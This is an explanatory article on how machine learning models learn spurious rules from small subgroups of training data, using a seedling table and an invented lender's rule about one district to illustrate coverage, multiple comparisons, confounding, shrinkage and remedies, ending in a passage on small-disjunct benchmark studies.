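# Spurious rules learned from small subgroups of training data

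## Learned rules, coverage and spurious correlation

A machine learning model is a predictive program built from examples instead of hand-written instructions, and it can learn patterns that appear in those examples by accident. A spurious rule has the form "if these conditions hold, predict this outcome". It fits the examples but does not reflect a cause of the outcome, and it may fail on new cases. Models easily learn such rules from a small subgroup, which is a set of only a few examples that share some feature, even when the whole dataset is large. For instance, a lender's model might reject everyone from one district because the lender's records held only a handful of applicants from there, all of them unsuccessful.

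### From examples to "if, then" statements

Each case in the training data has features, which are facts available at the time of prediction, and a label, the outcome to predict. A learning algorithm searches for a model whose predictions match the labels. Since a model could match them by memorising every case, developers set some cases aside before training. Accuracy on these held-out cases estimates how well the model generalises, meaning how accurate it is on cases not used in training.

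Suppose a grower keeps notes on ten seedlings and wants to predict which ones die.

| Seedling | Watering | Pot | Outcome (label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | daily | plain | lived |
| 2 | daily | plain | lived |
| 3 | daily | plain | lived |
| 4 | daily | plain | lived |
| 5 | daily | plain | lived |
| 6 | daily | glazed | died |
| 7 | weekly | glazed | died |
| 8 | weekly | plain | died |
| 9 | weekly | plain | died |
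| 10 | weekly | plain | lived |

A decision tree turns the table into a sequence of questions. The algorithm tries each possible question, keeps the one that produces the purest groups, and repeats the search inside each group. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the group that died. It is zero when all members have the same outcome and 0.5 when they divide evenly. Splitting by watering gives four seedlings watered weekly (three dead, impurity 0.375) and six watered daily (one dead, 0.278), for a weighted average of 0.317. Splitting by pot gives two seedlings in glazed pots (both dead, impurity 0) and eight in plain ones (two dead, 0.375), for a weighted average of 0.300. So the tree splits by glaze first, based on two seedlings, and by watering only among the plain pots.

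Each path from the first question to a final group gives one rule, as Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) explain in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*. This tree gives three:

- If the pot is glazed, predict death.
- If the pot is plain and watering is daily, predict survival.
- If the pot is plain and watering is weekly, predict death.

A rule learner produces similar statements without a tree. It finds one good rule, sets aside the cases that rule covers, and searches the rest for another. Other models, such as neural networks, contain no written rules. A neural network is a large set of numerical weights, and it has an implicit rule when a particular feature reliably pushes its output towards a particular label.

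None of these procedures looks for causes. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the algorithm finds. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that models tend to learn the spurious pattern when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one.

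### Coverage, confidence and base rate

Three numbers describe how a rule stands to its data. Let *a* be the number of training cases that meet the rule's conditions and have the predicted outcome, and *b* the number that meet the conditions but have a different outcome. Coverage is *a* + *b*, which one can also state as a share of the dataset. Confidence is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in the whole dataset, with no conditions at all. (Much of the literature also reports support, which counts *a* alone. For a rule with no exceptions, support and coverage are the same.)

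Four of the ten seedlings died, so the base rate of death is 40%. The rule "if watering is weekly, predict death" covers four seedlings and has a confidence of 75%. The rule "if the pot is glazed, predict death" covers two seedlings and has a confidence of 100%.

A rule's confidence has to be compared with the base rate, because a rule that predicted death with 40% confidence would add nothing to what the grower already knew. Coverage matters even more, because a rule that covers few seedlings can easily reach 100% confidence by chance. If a feature unrelated to survival marks two of the ten seedlings at random, the probability that both are among the four dead is (4/10) × (3/9), or about 13%. If the grower notes ten such features, independently of one another, the probability that at least one marks only dead seedlings is 1 − (13/15)¹⁰, or about 76%. An unrelated feature that marks four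 seedlings at random has only a 1 in 210 chance of marking exactly the four dead ones.

The same point holds for the death rate behind the rule. A true rate of 22% would produce two deaths out of two about one time in twenty. For twenty deaths out of twenty to be equally likely, the true rate would have to be about 86%. Kliegr and colleagues treat it as common knowledge in the field that rule learners produce chance rules with deceptively high confidence. When several rules together define one class, researchers call the rules that cover few cases small disjuncts.

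### Three sources of a spurious correlation

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found very few with a formal causal definition. Most judged whether a correlation was spurious by its effects, such as failing to hold on unseen data or causing social harm. For a rule learned from few cases, the correlation's origin matters more, and there are three main possible origins.

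One cause of spurious correlation is chance. Random variation can make a sample differ from the population it was drawn from, which *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls sampling noise. Bell and Wang give the example of a correlation between the phase of the moon and air pollution that disappears in a new sample. The two glazed pots may be another case.

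Another is confounding, where a third factor produces both the feature and the outcome. The moon's phase affects both tidal range and how bright the night is, so the two are correlated, although changing the tide would not make the night brighter. In the greenhouse, the grower might move seedlings that already look sickly into glazed pots, in which case sickness would lead to both the move and the death.

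The remaining source is an artefact of how people collected or labelled the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a bird dataset in which only the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. Bell and Wang recount a real case from Zech and colleagues' 2018 study of pneumonia detection in three American hospitals. Technicians lay a metal token on the patient before taking a chest X-ray. The token's position differs slightly between hospitals, and the network used the token to predict how common the disease was. In the greenhouse, a labelling artefact could arise if an assistant wrote "died" for every plant in a glazed pot because customers had already taken those plants home.

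More data of the same kind would correct only the chance correlation. Another thousand seedlings from the same greenhouse would include about two hundred in glazed pots, and if the original correlation arose by chance, their death rate would be close to that of the rest. If the grower still moves sickly plants into glazed pots, or the assistant still mislabels them, the extra data would make the false pattern look more certain. Confounding and artefacts require different data, from another greenhouse, another hospital or an experiment.

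Adding data is a slow way to remove even chance correlations when the subgroup is rare. If a feature occurs in one case out of 10,000, doubling a dataset of 20,000 raises its coverage from two cases to about four. The larger dataset also brings in new rare features, each of which could match a label perfectly by chance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* offers little help here because its formal treatment assumes that sampling adds no error, which is reasonable for large groups but not for a group of two.

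Held-out data drawn at random from the original data share its confounding and artefacts, so a rule that rests on either will pass a test on them. Held-out data can expose a rule that arose by chance, but only if they include cases that the rule covers. With a typical split of 80% for training and 20% held out, a feature with two training cases has an average of 0.5 held-out cases, and often has none.

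### Widespread and rare correlations

Most research on spurious correlation concerns patterns that run through the whole dataset. In the standard example, most waterbirds in a set of bird photographs appear against water, so a model can score well by using the background. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, distinguish such patterns from rare ones, which occur in very few training cases. They cite a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair on a pink background. The classifier then assigned a higher likelihood of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

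A widespread correlation usually has exceptions in the training data, such as a duck on a lawn, but a rare one may have none. This complicates the definition of a spurious attribute. Ye and colleagues define it as one that occurs with more than one label, so that it cannot determine the label by itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious, and that its strength should not determine whether it counts as spurious. The objection is right for small subgroups. In the table above, glazed pots occur with only one label, and the rule could still be an accident.

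An average score weights each group of cases by its size, so it hides failures on rare groups. If 100 cases in a test set of 1,000 show a bird against the "wrong" background and the model gets them all wrong, accuracy drops by ten percentage points, which is easy to notice. If only two cases belong to a rare subgroup and the model gets both wrong, accuracy drops by 0.2 points. For a model that is about 95% accurate, the sampling error on 1,000 cases is about 0.7 points, so a 0.2-point drop is too small to detect reliably. Yang and colleagues saw this in trained networks, where accuracy on ordinary test images hardly moved but accuracy on the same images with the spurious pattern added fell significantly. Naik, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Do Machine Learning Models Learn Statistical Rules Inferred from Data?* that overall accuracy does not distinguish fundamental errors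 from mundane ones. Their example is a top-performing street-scene model that labelled a box stretching across the whole picture as a car.

One remedy is to report the average loss (a measure of error) for the worst group instead of for the whole dataset. Ye and colleagues define a group as a combination of a label and a spurious attribute, compute the average loss within each group, and take the largest. This works for waterbirds on land because someone thought of that group beforehand, but nobody lists groups like politicians on pink backgrounds. Even if someone did, an accuracy computed from two cases could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

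### Why a rule reads as a reason

A score may not reveal a spurious rule, so it matters a good deal how people interpret the rule when they read it. *Causal Conditionals, Tendency Causal Claims and Statistical Relevance* reports that plain "if" sentences, such as "if you press the red button, the fire alarm goes off", seem to correspond systematically to claims about what tends to cause what. The rule "if the pot is glazed, the seedling dies" has the same grammar.

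Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where this impression comes from. *Williamson on indicatives and suppositional heuristics* suggests that people accept "if A, then C" only when A makes some relevant difference to C, though what counts as relevant remains open. *Coherence, not conditional meaning, accounts for the relevance effect* attributes the effect to listeners looking for the speaker's reason for putting the two clauses together, rather than to the word "if". Its participants read pairs of true clauses joined by "if", joined by "and" or placed side by side, and the wording made little or no difference to whether they saw a connection. A learned rule has no speaker's reason behind it, because an algorithm joined the clauses based on a count. If this account is right, rewording the rule without "if" would do little to remove the impression.

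Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions about the world?*, tested whether such explanations lead people to treat predictive factors as causes. In their first experiment, 93 people advised a friend who wanted a higher salary. Some saw only a list of nine factors, which ranged from education to owning an office plant. Others also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict a low salary. A third group also read an explanation, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if the friend had owned an office plant. The explanations made people significantly more willing to recommend acting on the factors, but did not change how well they expected the factors to predict salary. In a second experiment, the effect was weaker when people were reminded that AI systems capture correlations,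 which are not necessarily causal. The samples were modest and the scenario was invented. The explanations were also counterfactuals about single predictions, so the result applies to general rules only by analogy.

High confidence can lead people to overlook how few examples support a rule. Kliegr and colleagues compare two invented rules about films. The first has 80% confidence and covers 10% of the dataset, while the second, which names a particular director, has 90% confidence and covers 1%. Research on judgement suggests that people will favour the second rule, because they attend to the strength of evidence and neglect its amount. In a classic study, only 22% of participants saw that a small hospital will record more days on which over 60% of newborns are boys than a large one will. People are most overconfident when evidence is strong but scarce, as it is for a perfect rule with tiny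 coverage. Kliegr and colleagues recommend replacing percentages with whole numbers, such as "80 out of 100 films". They acknowledge that these findings come from psychology and have yet to be tested in experiments on rule learning itself.

Common sense helps readers reject some spurious rules. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) describes a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The model is easy to understand, but it contradicts what readers know about weather. Common sense doesn't rule out a rule about glazed pots, because it is easy to invent an explanation involving drainage. In the paper's crowdsourcing study, which collected about 3,000 judgements, people showed no preference for shorter rules and preferred longer ones in two of four domains. Adding a condition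 can never increase a rule's coverage, so a preference for detail may lead readers towards rules supported by fewer examples.

### Three claims that a rule can make

A reader can take "if the pot is glazed, predict death" to mean any of the following:

- The model uses the glaze to make its predictions.
- Glaze predicts death among new seedlings.
- Glaze kills seedlings.

Reading the tree shows that the claim about the model is true. The grower needs new seedlings in glazed pots to find out whether glaze predicts death, and has to intervene to find out whether it kills, for instance by tossing a coin to decide which seedlings get which pot. If the correlation arose by chance, the claim about the model is true and the other two are false. Under confounding, a feature can predict an outcome without causing it. Bell and Wang note, for example, that a model could forecast tides reasonably well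 from the brightness of the night. Conversely, a feature can be a cause even if the model leaves it out.

When a model is too complex to read, developers need a tool even to tell which features it uses. They apply a post-hoc explanation method, which estimates after training how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that such a method can aim to be faithful to the model or to the data, and that the right choice depends on the application. Achieving either aim does not establish causation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most of these methods compute associations, which are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and data even more rarely satisfy.

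Researchers, like lay readers, often treat an explanation of a model's behaviour as evidence about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) found this mistake in about 42.5% of 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, the two most common explanation methods. The team then tested both methods on simulated data where they knew the true relationships. The explanations often looked right on average, but some were far off even when the model predicted well. This happened mainly when features were correlated. Models with nearly identical accuracy could also produce very different explanations of the same data.

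## A worked example: a loan model that rejects one district

The lender in this example and all its figures are invented. In real records, it is often impossible to tell why a small subgroup shares an outcome, but here the cause of each outcome is part of the set-up.

The lender holds records of 4,000 past applications, four from each of 1,000 districts. It rejected 800 of them, so the base rate of rejection is 20%. It trains a model on the records to predict whether a new application would end in rejection. In District 417, the lender rejected all four applicants. The rule "if the applicant lives in District 417, predict rejection" therefore has a coverage of four and a confidence of 100%.

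A Finnish case partly resembles this one. In 2015, the company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who wanted to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no record of payment defaults, and a scoring system rated him by factors such as his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. It awarded points based on how common poor credit records were in each group. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in 2018 that this was discrimination. However, the system used population statistics rather than a rule learned from a handful of applicants.

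### Four rejections by chance

Suppose that the district makes no difference, and that every applicant has a 20% chance of rejection, independently of the others. The number of rejections in a district then varies by chance alone:

| Rejections among four applicants | Probability | Expected number of districts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4096 | 409.6 |
| 1 | 0.4096 | 409.6 |
| 2 | 0.1536 | 153.6 |
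| 3 | 0.0256 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 1.6 |

The bottom row gives the probability of four rejections out of four, which is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 1 in 625. With 1,000 districts, an average of 1.6 would show this pattern, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 80%. So even when districts are irrelevant, the data will usually contain at least one district where the rule "reject everyone" fits perfectly.

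The figure of 0.0016 applies to a district that someone picks before looking at the outcomes, while the 80% applies to the most extreme district in the records, which someone can only pick afterwards. A learning algorithm always picks afterwards, because it scores many candidates and keeps the best. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. It is also known as the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the tightest cluster of holes. *MAGIX* (2017), which presents a method for describing a complex model's behaviour in rules, attributes spurious rules that fail on unseen data to this fallacy.

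In a significance test, the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. District 417 has a p-value of 0.0016, which is well below 0.05, but this comparison doesn't account for the other 999 districts. The Bonferroni correction does so by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. No rule that covers four applicants can pass this stricter test, because 0.0016 is the lowest p-value that four applicants can produce. Six rejections out of six would also fail, at 0.000064, and seven out of seven would pass.

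Jensen (1997), in *Adjusting for Multiple Testing in Decision Tree Pruning*, used the Bonferroni correction when pruning decision trees, which means removing branches that the data do not support well enough. The correction led to better models. Jensen took this as evidence that multiple testing is an important cause of overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data.

A more recent approach makes each candidate rule a term in a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each term adds to the outcome. *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression* (2025) gives an example in which one rule linked a high salary to being male and having a very high grade average. The rule would have sounded reasonable to many readers, and it passed an initial filter, but its p-value was 0.46, so there was almost no support for it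 in the data.

### More conditions, more candidates

Most rules combine several conditions, which makes the search much larger. Suppose each application also records ten yes/no features, such as whether the applicant has borrowed before. A rule can combine a district with any of 20 conditions, since each feature can be "yes" or "no". It can also combine a district with conditions on two different features. There are 45 pairs of features and four possible answers for each pair, which gives 180 combinations. With zero, one or two added conditions, there are 1,000 × (1 + 20 + 180) = 201,000 candidate rules.

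Adding a condition can make an imperfect rule fit the data perfectly. By chance, the lender should expect about 26 districts with three rejections and one approval. If a condition holds for the three rejected applicants but not for the approved one, combining it with the district predicts rejection perfectly. When each feature is as random as a coin toss, a given condition does this with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. Twenty conditions therefore produce 1.25 perfect rules per district on average, or about 32 in total. These would be rules like "if the applicant lives in District 88 and has never borrowed before, predict rejection", each based on three people.

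A Bonferroni correction for 201,000 candidates would require ten rejections out of ten. That is stricter than necessary, because many candidates cover almost the same applicants and so are not separate chances of a false alarm. A lender that used this correction would miss many real patterns in small districts.

### Eight rejections through one broker

Now suppose that District 417 sent eight applications instead of four, and the lender rejected them all. The probability of this by chance is 0.2⁸, about 2.6 in a million. Multiplying by 1,000 districts gives 0.0026, which is still far below 0.05. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation. (If the lender had searched all 201,000 candidates, the corrected figure would be about 0.51 and the rule would fail, even though the pattern is not an accident.)

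All eight people applied through the same broker, who recruits customers only in District 417 and submits incomplete applications. The lender rejects incomplete applications from any district. The broker is therefore a confounder, because the broker both brought these residents into the records and caused their rejection. Someone from the district who submits a complete application online has the usual 20% chance of rejection.

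The rule passes the significance test because the test rules out only chance as an explanation. As with the sickly seedlings in glazed pots, neither more data from the same source nor a test on randomly held-out data would expose the confounding. The rule would fail once the broker retired, started sending complete paperwork or lost customers to the lender's website.

Whether the model finds the real cause depends on what the lender recorded. If the records show which papers were incomplete, and the lender has also rejected incomplete applications from other districts, then a rule about papers covers more cases than the rule about District 417, and many algorithms would prefer it. If the records don't cover papers, the district becomes a proxy for incomplete ones. If the records do cover papers but the broker sent all the incomplete applications in the dataset, then "papers incomplete" and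 "lives in District 417" cover the same eight applicants, and the data give no reason to choose one rule over the other.

One way to look for a hidden link is to search for rules that predict a feature instead of the outcome. The salary study, *Rule-Oriented Regression* (title shortened), gives an example. The rule "if experience is low, salary is low" leaves out gender, and only a search for what predicts experience can reveal that women in the dataset had less of it. Similarly, if the lender had recorded the broker's name, it could search for what predicts the broker and would find District 417.

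### How different algorithms pick up the rule

A rule learner that ranks rules by confidence immediately selects the rule about District 417, because that rule has the highest possible confidence, 100%.

A decision tree takes longer to single out the district. Before the first split, the Gini impurity of all 4,000 applications is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Separating the four applicants from District 417 leaves 3,996 others, of whom the lender rejected 796. This lowers the weighted average impurity only to about 0.3187, a gain of 0.0013. Suppose that the lender rejected 30% of applicants in the poorer half and 10% in the richer half. Splitting by income would then reduce impurity to 0.30, a gain of 0.02, about fifteen times as large. The tree would therefore split by income first.

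Groups are smaller further down the tree, so the same four people matter more. Suppose several questions have narrowed a group to 40 applicants with eight rejections, including the four from District 417. Separating those four reduces impurity from 0.32 to about 0.18. This gain of 0.14 is more than a hundred times the gain at the top of the tree. The rule about District 417 then comes at the end of a long list of other conditions, where a reader could easily overlook it. Requiring at least five training cases in every final group would block this rule, but the broker's eight applicants would still meet the requirement.

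Some trees open a separate branch for every value of a feature instead of separating one value from the rest. In these trees, district scores well from the first split. Even if districts are irrelevant, groups of four are purer than the whole dataset by chance, with an average impurity of 0.24. Splitting by district therefore reduces impurity by 0.08, four times as much as splitting by income.

Other models require numeric input, so they cannot use 1,000 district names directly. One solution is target encoding, which replaces each district's name with its past rejection rate. *A preprocessing scheme for high-cardinality categorical attributes in classification and prediction problems* presents a version of this method for features with many values, such as ZIP codes. In the simplest version, District 417 becomes 1.0 because all its past applications were rejected, so the input contains the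 spurious pattern before training begins.

Target encoding also hides how little evidence there is for each district. A model could learn the rule "if the district's past rejection rate is above 50%, predict rejection". By chance alone, about 27 districts would meet this condition. Together they would have about 109 past applicants, 83 of them rejected, so the rule would appear to have solid coverage and a confidence of 76%. But it combines 27 separate chance results, and new applicants from those districts would have a rejection rate of 20%.

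The cause of the error is that each applicant's own outcome contributes to the district's rate. scikit-learn's *TargetEncoder*, a tool in a widely used programming library, avoids this with a procedure called cross fitting. By default, it divides the training data into five parts and encodes each part using rates from the other four. A simplified version, in which each applicant's rate comes from the other three applicants in the district, makes the effect easy to calculate:

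- Without cross fitting, about 6 applicants have a district rate of 1.0, and the lender rejected all of them.
- With cross fitting, about 32 applicants have a district rate of 1.0. They include the same 6, plus about 26 approved applicants whose three neighbours were all unsuccessful.

The lender rejected only 20% of those 32 applicants, the same as the base rate, so the model can learn that the district's rate is useless for prediction. A scikit-learn demonstration shows that, without cross fitting, encoding an uninformative feature with very many values causes "catastrophic overfitting".

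Cross fitting gives less protection against the broker's rule. For each of the eight applicants, the other seven in the district were also rejected, so the district's rate stays at 1.0 even without the applicant's own outcome. Adding these eight to the 32 raises the rejection rate in that group to 36%, and the district is again somewhat useful for prediction.

Lenders can also use group averages without a learning algorithm. *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with the student lender Earnest, alleges that a hand-built scorecard rated applicants partly by the average default rate at their college. Earnest denies the allegations.

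### Why a test on held-out data misses the rule

Suppose the lender sets aside another 1,000 applications for testing, drawn at random from the same 1,000 districts. On average, one comes from District 417, and there is a 37% chance that none does. A wrong prediction for one applicant lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, well within the sampling error.

*MAGIX* suggests measuring each rule's confidence on held-out data and discarding the rule if its confidence is below the base rate there. This check would work well for a rule that covers fifty held-out cases, but with only one held-out case from District 417, a rule that arose by chance still has a 20% probability of passing.

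The harm becomes visible only if many people from District 417 apply. Suppose the lender opens a branch there and receives 300 applications, of which 80% deserve approval. The model rejects all 300, 240 of them by mistake. Approving everyone would have caused only 60 mistakes. If the lender handles 30,000 applications a year, the additional 180 mistakes reduce its overall accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which could still pass for ordinary variation even though the error rate for applicants from District 417 is 80%.

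The lender may never discover these mistakes, because it does not see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The problem gets worse if the lender adds the model's decisions to its records and trains a new model on them. District 417 would then have 304 rejections out of 304 applications. The rule began with four chance rejections, but it would now pass a significance test because the earlier model produced most of the labels. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate its earlier decisions.

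### Estimates that allow for small numbers

A simple remedy is to replace a rule's raw confidence with a more cautious estimate. The Laplace estimate adds one imaginary case with the predicted outcome and one without it. For a rule with *a* correct and *b* incorrect training cases, it is

(*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2).

The Laplace estimate for four rejections out of four is 5/6, or 83%. A broader rule with 85 rejections out of 100 has a lower raw confidence but a slightly higher Laplace estimate, at 84%. A rule learner that ranks rules by this estimate would therefore choose the broader rule first.

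The Laplace estimate changes the order of the rules, but it may not change the lender's decision, because 83% is still a strong prediction of rejection. The two imaginary cases pull the estimate towards 50%, although only 20% of applicants are unsuccessful. Shrinkage pulls it towards the base rate instead. If *p* is the base rate and *m* is a weight that the developer chooses, the estimate is

(*a* + *m* × *p*)/(*a* + *b* + *m*).

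With a weight of 10, this is the same as adding ten imaginary applications, two of them rejected. The estimate for District 417 then becomes (4 + 2)/(4 + 10) = 6/14, or 43%.

| Estimated rejection rate | Four out of four | Eight out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 100% | 100% |
| Laplace estimate | 83% | 90% |
| Shrinkage, weight 10 | 43% | 56% |
| Shrinkage, weight 100 | 23% | 26% |

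If the model predicts rejection above 50%, a weight of 10 removes the chance rule but keeps the broker's rule. A weight of 100 removes both, but it would also hide a serious problem in a district with 30 rejections out of 40, where the estimate would be only 36%. Shrinkage corrects for the amount of evidence, regardless of whether it comes from a broker. With enough applications through the broker, the model would keep the broker's rule at any fixed weight.

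The right weight depends on how much the districts' true rejection rates vary. *Supervised Encoding Methods* explains shrinkage in Bayesian terms. The developer starts with a prior, a distribution describing how the true rates vary overall, and combines it with the data from each category. Estimates for categories with little data stay close to the prior. If the prior is a beta distribution, a common choice, a weight of 10 implies that the districts' true rejection rates have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With that much variation, the lender would expect about seven all-rejected districts out of 1,000. It found only one, which is close to the 1.6 that chance alone would produce, so it should choose a much larger weight.

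Empirical Bayes methods make this adjustment by estimating the prior from the data. scikit-learn uses such a method by default but lets developers set the weight themselves. In its example, 20 dogs have an average value of 82.65, and the average for all animals is 44.3. The encoded value for dogs is 80.8 with a weight of 1 and 44.4 with a weight of 5,000, which matches the formula above.

Developers should check how an automatic method treats perfect rules. Some formulas set each category's shrinkage weight in proportion to how much its outcomes vary. District 417's four outcomes are identical, so the weight is zero and the estimate stays at 100%, even though this is the case that most needs shrinkage.

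Shrinkage can also use a more local average than the base rate. *A preprocessing scheme for high-cardinality categorical attributes* proposes this for ZIP codes, which form a hierarchy of larger and smaller areas. With a weight of 10, the estimate for District 417 is 39% if the surrounding region has a rejection rate of 15%, and 50% if the region's rate is 30%. This makes sense when neighbouring districts are similar, but a broker who works across the whole region would distort the regional average too.

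### Shuffling the labels

Another remedy is to test how good a rule the algorithm finds when the labels are unrelated to the applications. The lender keeps the applications unchanged but shuffles their labels, so that 800 randomly chosen applications count as rejected. It then reruns the whole search and records the best rule. After repeating this a thousand times, it can compare the original rule with the best rules from the shuffled data.

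About 80% of the shuffled datasets would contain a rule as good as four rejections out of four. The lender would conclude that the rule about District 417 is no better than chance. If the search also included the ten yes/no features, almost every shuffled dataset would contain perfect rules that cover three or more applicants.

The lender must repeat the whole search for each shuffle, including any steps that select features or adjust settings. If the lender shuffled the labels but checked only District 417 each time, it would find four rejections in about 0.16% of the shuffles. This is the same misleading p-value as before, which ignores the other districts the algorithm could have chosen. Repeating the search also avoids the main weakness of the Bonferroni correction. Overlapping rules succeed or fail together in the shuffled data, so the lender does not have to count them or treat them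 as independent.

An ordinary shuffle of the labels breaks every link between features and outcomes, including real ones, which can make a district look more important than it is. Suppose the four applicants in District 417 all had very low incomes, and such applicants have a 60% chance of rejection in any district. The probability that all four are rejected is then 0.6⁴, or 13%, even if the district is irrelevant. To test what the district adds, the lender can leave the labels in place and shuffle the district names among applicants with similar incomes.

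Neither kind of shuffle reveals the broker's role. Only about one in 390,000 shuffled datasets would contain eight rejections out of eight for District 417. The lender would correctly conclude that the pattern is not due to chance but still not know the cause.

### Holding out whole districts

A random split puts applicants from the same district in both the training and the test data. The model can then score better on the test by memorising facts about particular districts, including facts about their brokers. To prevent this, the lender can train on 800 districts and test on the other 200. A rule about District 417 then cannot improve the test score, because no district is in both sets.

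Comparing the two scores is informative when the problem is widespread. Suppose similar brokers work in 50 of the 1,000 districts and cause the rejection of every applicant there. With a random split, a model that memorised those districts could gain up to five percentage points in accuracy. This gain would disappear in a test on new districts. The gap would show that the model relies on local information, but not whether that information is spurious, since a factory closure could also be a real reason for more rejections in one district.

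For a single district, the gap would be too small to notice. Holding out whole districts also does little to expose a chance rule, because the rule never applies to the test cases. The method is mainly useful for estimating how the model would perform in places outside its training data, and for detecting confounding that affects many districts.

The held-out group has to be large enough to contain the suspected cause. If a broker works in six neighbouring districts, holding out one leaves five in the training data. A model that also sees the applicant's region could learn a rule about the region from those five and apply it to the sixth. The lender would then have to hold out the entire region. Scikit-learn's GroupKFold splitter can keep groups together automatically.

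### Changing only the district

The lender can test directly whether the model uses the district by changing only the district in an application. It takes one applicant and runs the model once with each of the 1,000 district names. If the model approves the applicant in 999 districts and rejects them in District 417, the lender has found the rule.

This test takes little effort and requires no applicants from District 417. It exposes both the chance rule and the broker's rule, because the model uses the district in both cases. The comparison also mattered in Finland. AlgorithmWatch reports that the man Svea Ekonomi refused would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

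The choice of applicant matters when a rule has several conditions. If the rule about District 417 applies only to people with two particular yes/no features, and half of applicants have each feature, only a quarter of applicants will trigger it. Testing 20 randomly chosen applicants reduces the probability of missing the rule to about 0.3%. This requires 20,000 predictions, which most models can make quickly.

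Other fields, such as a postcode, a telephone prefix or the nearest branch, may also reveal where someone lives. If the model uses one of these as a proxy, changing only the district will have no effect. The lender has to change all the related fields together, or it may wrongly conclude that location does not matter.

A change in the prediction shows that the model uses the district, but not whether the original rejections came from chance, a broker or a real local problem.

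### Gathering new cases

The lender can test the rule on new applications. If the original rejections were due to chance, each new applicant from District 417 has an 80% probability of approval, and a single approval would disprove the rule that applicants from the district are always rejected. The probability of at least one approval is 96% with two new applicants and over 99% with three. Since these applicants are rare in random samples, the lender would have to seek them out.

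The lender should judge the rule by the new cases alone. The original four rejections drew attention to District 417, so including them would bias the estimate. Suppose ten more people apply and two are rejected. The new cases alone give a rejection rate of 20%. Adding the original four gives 6/14, or 43%, the same figure as shrinkage with a weight of 10. The staff who decide the new applications should not see the model's prediction, since it could influence the labels.

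To estimate the real rejection rate in District 417, the lender needs every new applicant from a given period, whatever the outcome, not only those who contradict the rule. *RuleExplorer* (2024) describes a credit example in which spurious associations explained most of the twenty most anomalous rules. One suggestion there was to add especially those applicants who met a rule's conditions but had the opposite outcome. Favoring such cases would weaken a sound rule as much as a spurious one.

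The lender needs applications from residents who don't use the broker, such as those who apply online, because new applications through the broker would repeat the confounding. It could also ask the original eight applicants to reapply with complete papers. If the district is irrelevant, the lender should expect to approve about six of them.

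## Rules that cover few cases in thirty benchmark datasets

The figures in the loan example were invented, but since 1989 researchers have measured how often low-coverage rules fail on benchmarks, which are public datasets for comparing algorithms. They train a decision tree or a rule learner, sort its rules by how many training cases each covers, and count the errors on held-out cases. The rules that cover the fewest cases, called small disjuncts, fail far more often than the others, but deleting them doesn't always improve the model.

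### Small disjuncts in a chess endgame

Holte, Acker and Porter (1989), in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, examined models from earlier work and found small disjuncts in a variety of fields. They then compared error rates in two of those fields, one of them a chess endgame that they studied with ID3, an early tree algorithm. Rules of size five or less covered 12% of the examples and produced 57% of the errors, according to Fordham University's *Small Disjuncts*, a summary of this research. An example covered by one of these rules was therefore about ten times as likely to be misclassified as any other.

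A rule's size here is its support, *a*, the number of training cases it classifies correctly, rather than its coverage. If a rule predicts the more common of two outcomes among the cases it covers, its size is at least half its coverage.

Holte and colleagues deleted all the small disjuncts. Other rules then applied to the cases these had covered, and misclassified them even more often. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants with high incomes, except for a few who are already in default elsewhere. If the exception were deleted, the model would approve those few as well.

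They also tried making the small disjuncts as specific as possible, by adding every condition that a rule's training cases had in common. In the loan example, "lives in District 417" might become "lives in District 417, rents, and has never borrowed before". The longer rules were much more accurate, but they applied to fewer new cases. The large rules then classified the remaining cases and had a higher error rate as a result, so the overall error rate stayed roughly the same.

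### Error concentration

Weiss and Hirsh (2000) extended the measurements to 30 datasets in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*. Earlier studies had each used one or two. They modified C4.5, a widely used decision tree program, to record the size of every leaf, the group of cases at the end of a path through the tree. They let the tree keep splitting until each leaf contained only one outcome. For each dataset, they averaged ten runs, each holding out a different tenth of the data.

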